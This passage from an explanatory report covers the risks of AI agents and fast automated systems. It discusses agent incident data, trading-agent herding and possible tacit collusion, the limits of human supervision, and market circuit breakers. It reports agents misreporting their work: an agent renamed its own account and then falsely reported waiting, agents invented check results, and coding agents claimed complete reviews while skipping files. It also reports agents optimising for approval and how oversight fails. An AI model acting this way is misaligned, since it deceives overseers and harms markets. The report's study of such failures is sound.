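| All 12 types | 242 | 453 | 695 |

In 54 of the 60 reported incidents where the problem was visible but too late to stop, the system was acting with high autonomy. This 90 percent share is not a failure rate, and those 54 cases make up 22 percent of all the high-autonomy incidents. Part of the pattern also follows from the definitions, because a user who takes part at every step usually has a chance to object.

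Only 38 of the 152 unnoticed errors happened at high autonomy, partly because there were far fewer high-autonomy incidents. Unnoticed errors appear in 16 percent of the high-autonomy incidents and 25 percent of the low-autonomy ones. Many of the low-autonomy cases were documents that looked correct, such as a A$440,000 report with invented academic references that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. Of the 42 failed attempts to intervene, 17 happened at high autonomy. Such failures appear in 7 percent of the high-autonomy incidents and 6 percent of the low-autonomy ones. Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between the counts, because the counts describe what the public record contains and not how often agents fail.

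Incident repositories that rely on news reports can give a distorted picture of which errors agents make most often. Suppose that agents wrongly delete 100 databases and send 10,000 wrong invoices. If journalists hear about one deletion in ten but only one wrong invoice in 10,000, the repositories will contain ten deletions and one invoice. They will also miss many errors that somebody caught in time and accidents that companies didn't disclose. Above all, nobody has counted the tasks that agents completed without trouble, so the incidents can't show whether agents are more or less reliable than the people or programs they replaced.

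The search missed some cases. When the researchers checked 280 of the records they had left out, they found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests roughly 230 among all 2,775 left out. All 23 fitted an existing type of failure, so the list of types is probably more complete than the counts.

Because all 12 types occur at both levels, Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form a failure takes rather than whether one happens. Their evidence supports the point about form better than the point about whether failures happen, because their collection contains only failures and so can't show how many closer supervision prevented.

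### Where errors enter a long task

An early error matters more if later steps depend on it. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1 percent chance of adopting a false belief that it never corrects. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one such belief is 63 percent. If the agent instead corrected half of its false beliefs, the chance of at least one uncorrected belief would fall to 39 percent. If the chance of an uncorrected false belief at each step were 0.1 percent, the chance over 100 steps would be about 10 percent. Reid and colleagues note that agents work best in software engineering, where programs can check the results and errors are found quickly. Long-range planning often has no correct answer to compare with, so early errors can compound.

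*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended, it had copied nothing, and the account still had the wrong name.

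The agent took 98 actions in about 22 minutes, or one every 13 seconds. A person could have followed each step, so this is not machine speed by the definition used for trading programs. But 200 such agents running at once would take about 15 actions a second, far too many for one reviewer. Counting actions is also a poor way to measure risk. Only two of the 98, renaming the account and misdirecting the message, changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused all the trouble.

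Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. For each run, they looked for the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. This error typically came 18 percent of the way through the run. In 42 percent of the runs, it was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26 percent, the agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it never performed. In a further 11 percent, it misread or ignored what it had observed.

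In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the false belief before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, an agent assigned to check the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something had gone wrong, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan based on the same false belief and soon got stuck again.

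Restarting from a saved copy would not have helped much either. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. Engineers can often fix an ordinary program by reversing its latest update, but when an agent fails there may be no such update.

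The study included only failed runs, and some of these figures would look different in another sample. Agents that noticed contradictory evidence and changed course may well have succeeded, so the results don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. The study also looked for the earliest relevant error, which pushes the starting point towards the beginning of a run. Human reviewers had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the new study placed the error before that mark in 37, at the same step in 40, and later in 11. Claude did the annotation, and no person has yet checked a sample of it. The agents worked in closed test environments, where almost nothing they did affected the outside world.

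The study found one problem without relying on Claude's judgment. In one collection of 58 failed runs, 26 crashed when the AI model provider's filter blocked a request. In 25 of those, the ordinary software around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's human reviewers had blamed an agent in all 25. An agent may also have made a mistake earlier in some of these runs, but anyone who tried to prevent the failures by improving the agents would have missed the crash.

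### How similar agents could sell together

Agents that work as intended can still cause trouble in a market. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole, considered what might happen if many agents reacted to similar information. They could move deposits and investments faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, warned the same month that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep*, Hall had asked whether wider use of AI models could harm financial stability.

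The formula for the sterling crash shows the danger from similar agents most clearly. In it, each fall of 1 percent lowers the price by another g percent. Suppose agents run 100 funds of equal size, and after each fall every fund either sells or buys the same amount. If all 100 sell, g is 0.9. Each fund that buys cancels out one that sells.

| Funds that sell | Funds that buy | g | Total fall after a first fall of 1% |
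|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 90 | 10 | 0.72 | 3.6% |
| 80 | 20 | 0.54 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 1% |
| 40 | 60 | −0.18 | 0.8% |

In this example, ten funds that disagree with the other 90 prevent almost two-thirds of the fall. If most of the funds treat a lower price as a bargain, the agents make the market steadier than it would be without them. This is the argument for varied models. It fits a June 2026 warning by Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, that agents could amplify volatility in times of stress *if* they respond in the same way to similar prompts, as reported in The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

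Buying models from different companies may not provide this variety, since such models often make the same mistakes on test questions, though nobody knows how far that carries over to trading. Even agents that judge a share's value differently may follow the same rules about risk, as the high-frequency traders of 2010 did by keeping their holdings small. A fund that wants to buy after a fall can't if its lender demands money back or its own loss limit forces it to sell. The ten funds in the table would prevent a crash only if their owners let them keep buying while they were losing money.

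Breeden also worried that an agent's objectives might drift from its original goals. For example, an agent meant to invest cautiously might start pursuing short-term gains. Drift is harder to test for than herding, because a fund's agent could follow its instructions for months before anyone saw a difference in its trades.

### Could trading agents learn to collude?

AI agents can herd just by reacting alike, but they might also collude by holding back from competing, even without exchanging messages. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), featuring the finance professors Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou, presents research on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors. Positive-feedback investors are people or programs that buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

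In an invented example, two agents know a share is worth $20. Both buy until the price reaches $22. Trend-following investors notice the rise and push the price to $25, and the agents sell to them on the way up. When the buying stops, the price returns to $20, and the trend followers bear the loss.

The scheme fails if either agent takes a quick profit by selling at $22, because the sale would stop the price rise that both were waiting for. This is how competition between informed traders normally keeps prices close to what shares are worth. But an agent that plans several steps ahead, or learns from thousands of trials, might find that it earns more by waiting, provided the other agent waits too. Neither would have to place fake orders, as Sarao did, or make an agreement that an investigator could find.

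How likely this is depends on how many informed traders there are. Two agents may each learn what the other tends to do, but among fifty, one early seller is enough to spoil the plan, and any agent that holds back risks being left with overpriced shares. Differences between models could help here too, because an agent can predict a copy of itself more easily than it can predict a different model.

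Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, also warned on 16 November that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, and that greater reliance on AI models could lead to herding, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. He said that agents managing people's bank accounts could turn a rumour about a bank into a run much faster than customers would, even if each agent did exactly what its customer wanted. A customer who reads the rumour on a Friday evening may wait to see what the bank says, while an agent could move her money within seconds. Business Quarter reported that some financial institutions have restricted other companies' automated access to customer accounts. Such restrictions would slow a run, but they also stop customers from using agents for ordinary payments.

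### How much trading do AI agents do?

Very little seems to have changed so far. Few trading programs are agents of the kind described here. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that Hall told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. On 1 April 2026, the Financial Policy Committee found that firms had not yet deployed agents in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but warned that the risk could rise rapidly, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. In June, Breeden said investors used AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. In November, the committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited.

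Human traders agreed, although they have an obvious interest in the answer. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80 percent had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Business Quarter reports that, in the same survey, 46 percent of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy.

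Two percent of 105 firms is about two. The survey covered every use of agents, from customer service to software, so those two may not use them for trading. It also describes only the firms that took part. But an agent confined to set limits may still do harm if those limits are too loose, as the hard limits on Citigroup's trader were.

Because there is so little real trading to observe, the Bank of England is using simulations. In Project Logos, it works with the innovation arm of the BIS to study agents that act as portfolio managers in artificial markets. Breeden said the Bank, the BIS and Germany's central bank want to know whether agents herd and what officials could do about it, such as creating a kill switch for the whole market.

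A simulation lets researchers repeat the same crash with identical agents and then with varied ones, which they can't do in a real market. But the results depend on who else is in the simulation. The agents' selling will look harmless if the researchers include many patient human investors with money to spend, while almost any selling will look like a crash if there are none. The results also depend on which model the agents use, and firms may replace that model long before regulators finish writing rules based on the test.

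The number of firms that use trading agents is only a rough guide to the danger, since a single fund's selling program set off or at least worsened the crash of 6 May 2010.

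## Can a person supervise a machine that acts faster than thought?

A common answer to the risks of AI agents, trading programs and automated weapons is to have a person watch and step in when something goes wrong. That person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Psychologists have timed each of these steps, often with drivers.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Notice | about half a second to look back at the road after an alarm |
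| Understand | 7 to 12 seconds to work out where the surrounding cars are |
| Decide | about 0.15 seconds longer each time the number of options doubles |
| Act | about a quarter of a second to move a foot to the brake |

The second row comes from a laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter, who showed people short videos of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Participants needed closer to 20 seconds to judge the other cars' speeds. The other rows are round figures from many experiments.

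Drivers who have to take back control of an automated car usually do so before they understand the traffic. Across 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers took back control in about 2.7 seconds on average. In a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers with five seconds' warning acted sooner than drivers with seven, but checked their mirrors less and braked more. When nothing was urgent, drivers in a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton took from 2 to 26 seconds to take back control.

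A program that performs 1,000 actions a second would complete 2,700 in the 2.7 seconds a driver takes, on average, to take over. Drivers also have an easier job than most supervisors, such as Knight's staff, because they already know what a road should look like.

### Why watching is harder than doing

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better automation can leave people less able to supervise it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the hardest cases to human operators. Because the machine also does the routine work that used to keep their skills fresh, operators are out of practice when something unusual happens and they have to take over.

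Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor an automated system effectively. Research on vigilance had found that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Training and rest breaks can help with these problems, but not with another that Bainbridge raised. If a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more information faster than a person can, a person can't check those decisions as the computer makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

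People also tend to accept an automated aid's output, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about two-thirds of the students using it followed the recommendation, although the gauges contradicted it. Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but professional pilots made similar errors in related experiments.

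Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem, alarm fatigue. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were real for different groups. About nine in ten students answered alarms at roughly the rate they were real, so when a quarter were real, they answered about a quarter. This saves effort, but a person who does this and can't tell real alarms from false ones will miss about three-quarters of the real ones. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, as with the detector of rare errors described earlier, that person would miss nearly all the real ones.

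It is hard to choose how often a system should sound an alarm, because people stop responding when alarms are frequent, and when alarms are very rare, they come to assume that silence means all is well.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras.

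| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | has not yet detected Herzberg | looks down |
| 5.6 | detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | still looking down |
| 2.6 | classifies her as a bicycle, but does not predict that she will cross the car's path | still looking down |
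| 1.5 | switches to "unknown object" and plans to steer around her | still looking down |
| 1.2 | recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes | still looking down |
| 1 | still holding back the brakes | looks up |
| 0.2 | sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | watching the road |
| 0.02 | hands over control | turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so although she was walking steadily across the road, it kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane.

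The software was designed to wait one second after detecting an emergency before it braked. During that second, it would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator would take over. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The worry was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not say that sudden braking caused these collisions. But the delay made the operator the main safeguard, and the car did not alert her when the second began.

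The delay contributed to the collision, but so did Uber's limits on how hard the software could brake and how quickly it could increase the braking. Within those limits, the car needed about 140 feet to stop from 44 miles an hour, so it had to start braking at least two seconds before impact. By the time it recognised the emergency, only 1.2 seconds remained. The software was also not designed to brake hard just to lessen the impact of a collision it could no longer avoid within those limits.

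The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alarm had warned her that the automated system was switching off, and she had taken control in three seconds, but the alarm for the crash itself sounded only a fifth of a second before impact.

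Her inattention was a serious failure, but the job encouraged it. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB's list of contributing causes included Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

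Better software might have saved Herzberg even with the same operator. Uber told investigators that its revised version would have recognised her and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Even so, a simple automatic brake looks like a better last safeguard here than an operator who had watched the same road dozens of times.

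### When the person should give way

The strongest evidence against always giving a person the final say comes from aviation. Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre, and the designers assumed they would begin within five seconds.

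On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. He noticed the danger late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the automatic collision avoidance system on board the aircraft (TCAS) instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

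Either plan would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The controller's plan relied on the Boeing staying level, and TCAS relied on the Tupolev climbing. The collision therefore shows how dangerous it is to leave open who has the final say when only seconds remain, but it doesn't prove that machines make better decisions than controllers. The rules had been unclear, and aviation authorities afterwards told pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise. TCAS was the better choice because it measures the distance between aircraft directly and coordinates both of them, while a controller works from a radar picture that is several seconds old and has to reach each crew by radio.

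Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that can take control from the pilot. A pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness as blood drains from his head, and a warning can't help him then. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and waits until almost the last moment when it can still avoid the ground. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up and hands control back. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out and his aircraft went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft up as the student was regaining consciousness.

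The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers ranked avoiding harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third, because pilots would have switched it off if it had interrupted their low flying. Acting so late also keeps false alarms rare, because a competent pilot would nearly always have pulled up by then.

Systems that keep an aircraft away from the ground or from other aircraft have a narrow task. They can measure the hazard well, from a terrain map or from signals between aircraft, and their default action is usually safe, because a short climb rarely hurts anyone. MCAS, the software in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, also had a narrow task, but it measured the hazard with a single sensor, and its action, pushing the nose down, is dangerous near the ground. A Patriot battery, which can fire at the wrong aircraft, has no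 safe default. For a trading program, stopping is fairly safe if the firm can afford to hold what it owns. An AI agent with access to e-mail, files and payments has no narrow task, and its designers can't list every hazard beforehand, so people tend to fall back on human supervision.

### How well people oversee AI agents

People often miss an agent's errors even when they can take as long as they like. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 participants each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an error that made an automatic check fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the check didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

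Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a known result. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A firm would therefore have learned little about which code was wrong by asking its reviewers how sure they were.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each attempt to check an agent's work. Most did more than run the required check, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

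| What the participant did | Number of the 71 silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one additional check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect in other ways. The largest loss is between the first two rows, where people made an effort but without a specific target. In five cases, the participant misread evidence of the error that was on the screen.

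Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The agent that renamed its own account in the simulated software company acted every 13 seconds, so it would have taken about 50 more actions in the time a successful reviewer needed for one short function. Successful reviewers also spent more of their time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking, so an employer who judged reviewers by their activity might reward the wrong ones.

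A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in that second group, so the real difference may be much smaller. Success also varied from 8 percent on the hardest task to 75 percent on the easiest, and one participant said he had checked less because the tasks felt unimportant. But two-thirds of the tasks contained an error, while reviewers at work may see one error in hundreds of tasks, which gives them far less reason to keep looking.

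Participants did better after they saw how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. They may just have learned the tasks, but most supervisors of agents don't get such quick feedback.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the skills it requires. An agent that keeps asking for permission causes approval fatigue, in which its user starts to approve requests without reading them. If developers train the next version of the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than correct. The paper supports this argument with a review of other research, but nobody has yet followed supervisors of AI agents for years to see whether their skills decline.

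One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise a series of actions that is already under way. This difference doesn't show that people can't adapt. Programmers may learn which actions deserve attention, much as pilots learned which warnings did. But they can learn this only if they find out when they were wrong, and an agent's silent errors may not be discovered for months.

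Agents could also check each other, but Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a test in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68 percent of runs. In most of those runs, the agents either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files.

### What people can still do

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that software developers supervise agents in at least four ways. They set controls beforehand, plan the work with the agent, watch it as it runs, and review the result. Only watching requires the person to keep up with the machine, so the other three remain possible when it acts too fast to follow.

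People can set limits on an automated system in advance, when they have time to think. A manager can take a week to decide how much an agent may spend in a day, and software can enforce her decision within a millisecond. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, recommends enforcing such limits outside the agent, so that they hold whatever the agent decides to do. The manager still has to foresee which limits will matter, and Citigroup's limits were too high to stop the trader's order.

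People can also approve individual steps if there are few enough. If a firm ran 200 agents like the one in the simulated software company, and required approval only for actions that change something outside the agent, it would get roughly 1,100 requests an hour. At a minute per request, reviewing them would take 18 people. If one in ten of these actions is irreversible and only those need approval, two people could do the work. But somebody has to decide beforehand which actions are irreversible, and software has to recognise them reliably. If an agent deleted a backup with a command nobody had listed, it would not trigger a request.

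Many firms already limit how long their agents act without human intervention. In a survey of 86 deployed systems that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Systems with almost the same accuracy when working alone can also need different amounts of review. In another study they cite, people had to review 39 percent of one such system's work and 30 percent of another's to reach the same reliability.

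Mitchell and colleagues suggest keeping reviewers alert by asking them to write down their own answer before they see the agent's, and by planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether they notice. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find when the agent makes no mistakes. But testing reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the results to punish them instead of giving them a break.

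Reviewing a machine's actions afterwards can't undo the irreversible ones, but it can stop an error from continuing for months, and it lets people work at their own pace. It can also reveal that supervision has failed. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators and could have checked the recordings at any time, but it rarely did. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds.

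## Which automatic limits and stops work?

Limits that people set in advance can act at several points. A trading firm can block a bad order before it leaves, cap how much its programs buy, or stop the programs when something goes wrong. An early safeguard leaves less damage to repair, but it is based on less information. For example, a check on a single order can't detect that the same mistaken order has already been sent hundreds of times.

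### Checks before an order leaves

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule that Knight broke, requires American brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. Before the SEC adopted the rule in 2010, some brokers let customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name without any check. Now the broker's software must reject an order that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, that has an unreasonable price or size, or that looks like a duplicate. With few exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

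The EU has had similar rules since January 2018, and Britain kept them after leaving. A firm that trades by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages it sends. Once a strategy has run a set number of times, the firm's system must switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

The throttle suits errors like Knight's because it works even if nobody knows the cause. Knight's router made about 19,000 trades for each of the 212 customer orders. If it had stopped after 1,000 trades per order, it would have made at most 212,000 trades instead of 4 million. At the average loss per trade, Knight would have lost about $24 million instead of $460 million.

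Both sets of rules largely let firms choose their own limits. Firms have a reason to set them loosely, because a blocked order costs money that day, while a loose limit like Citigroup's costs nothing until something goes wrong. Nobody can count the losses that such checks have prevented across the industry, because firms rarely publish the orders their software rejects.

### Releasing changes in stages

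A company can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to a few machines first, a method called a canary release. The company extends the release if those machines run normally and restores the old version if they fail. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty rule to 1 percent of machines and waited, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Rarer faults are harder to catch this way. If a fault affects a share q of machines, the chance that a first stage of n machines includes at least one affected machine is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a fault that affects one machine in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 machines has about a 10 percent chance of revealing it. A 95 percent chance would require about 30,000 machines.

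A staged rollout can catch errors in new code only if the first stage runs that code. Knight installed its update in stages over several days but found no problems because the orders that activated the code did not arrive until 1 August. Google could probably have contained its June 2025 outage by staging both the faulty code and the data that activated it. However, staging a security update over a day leaves some customers unprotected until it reaches them.

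### Actions that people approve in advance

In computer security, a program may have to block an attack before anyone can approve the decision. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes that an accountable person define beforehand an "action envelope" of actions that the organisation can reverse quickly enough to tolerate a mistake. The program may take these actions immediately, and people check a sample afterwards. The program must wait for approval before taking any other action, and may not take one that can't wait.

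For example, a program could block an internet address without human approval if the block expires automatically. It could also install a software patch on a few machines if the patch has passed fixed tests and the machines will restore the old version after a failure. But it could not disable a control or loosen its own limits, however urgent the situation.

Ghanem predicts that when a system takes many actions, checking a sample of well-bounded ones will catch more errors than asking people to approve every action. The prediction fits what psychologists know about tired reviewers, but the paper is a design argument and reports no experiment.

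Even actions that look reversible can do lasting harm. The health checks at AWS made the outage worse, although they could always put back the equipment they removed. If a faulty detector blocked 50,000 of an online shop's customers for ten minutes each, the blocks would expire, but the shop would not recover many of the lost sales. Ghanem therefore adds a rate limit to automatic blocking.

### Limits on rate and position

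A common kind of rate limit gives a system r new permissions to act each second and lets it save up to b unused ones. In T seconds, the system can take at most b + r × T actions. If b is 100 and r is 10, a program that would otherwise take 600,000 wrong actions in ten minutes can take only 6,100, though the loss keeps growing until somebody notices.

A position limit caps what a program may own or owe, so the position stops growing even if the error continues. The limit has to use the right measure of the position. At Knight, a limit on the net position, purchases minus short sales, would have counted only about $350 million, while a limit on the sum of the two would have counted $6.65 billion, 19 times as much. Software also has to enforce the limit, and Knight's did not.

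The limit should block only orders that make a position larger. Otherwise, a firm that reaches it can't sell what it bought by mistake.

### Price bands on single shares

After some shares sold for a penny in the 2010 flash crash, American exchanges introduced a system called Limit Up–Limit Down. For each share, software averages the trade prices from the previous five minutes and sets a band around that average. For most large companies, the band is 5 percent in each direction for most of the day. If the average is $40, nobody can sell below $38, even with a stop-loss order. If sellers are offering shares at $38 and buyers don't take them all within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

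The bands prevent most absurd prices, but frequent pauses can disrupt the market in other ways. On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall at the opening, exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in more than 450 shares and funds. Traders found it hard to value a fund while some of the shares it held weren't trading, which made them less willing to buy it. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that pauses on Nasdaq helped traders settle on a new price but were followed by higher volatility and wider spreads.

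The software behind the bands can also fail. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes them triggered trading pauses in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, worth more than $600,000 each, traded at $185.10 before the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading and cancelled the mistaken sales.

### Speed bumps

The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through 38 miles of coiled cable. During the delay, it updates the prices of some waiting orders to match those on other exchanges, so faster traders can't exploit outdated prices. Unlike batch auctions, the delay lets trading continue without a break.

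A speed bump does almost nothing to contain an error, because it delays each order slightly without reducing the number that arrive each second. Knight's router made a trade about every 680 microseconds, so the IEX delay would have held it back by about half the time between trades.

A delay that applies only to some orders can also shift costs to other people. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying orders that would trade immediately, but exempted those of market makers who met certain conditions. Chen, Foley and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017) that fast market makers used the delay to withdraw their offers when they saw a large order trading elsewhere, which made trading more expensive on other exchanges.

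### Circuit breakers for the whole market

American exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. These two halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

The index closed at 1,165.87 the day before the 2010 flash crash, so today's rules would have set the three thresholds for 6 May at about 1,084, 1,014 and 933. The index fell to about 1,066, which would have stopped trading in shares at about 2:45 p.m. Under the rules of the time, only a 20 percent fall would have stopped trading that late in the day. A halt would have protected many of the people whose shares sold for a penny. It might have done little else for the market, since prices began to recover within minutes of a five-second pause in futures trading.

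The present thresholds first stopped trading at the start of the pandemic, four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2020 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March 2020 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March 2020 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March 2020 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index ended below the level that had stopped trading, but it never set off the 13 percent halt. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. That may be right, but the exchanges were judging their own system, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts. The halts are meant to give people time to find buyers, check for errors and raise cash, not to prevent a justified fall.

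China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four days. On 4 January 2016, its first day, a 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes. Within minutes of the restart, the fall reached 7 percent, which closed the market for the day. On 7 January both halts came within the first half hour, the second after only about two minutes of renewed trading. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

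The two Chinese thresholds were too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points closed the market for the day. In the United States, it takes a further fall of six points after the first halt to cause a second 15-minute halt, and a further fall of 13 points to close the market. The breaker probably wasn't the only cause of the selling. Investors were also worried about the falling yuan and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and Chinese shares fell further that month without the breaker.

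### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

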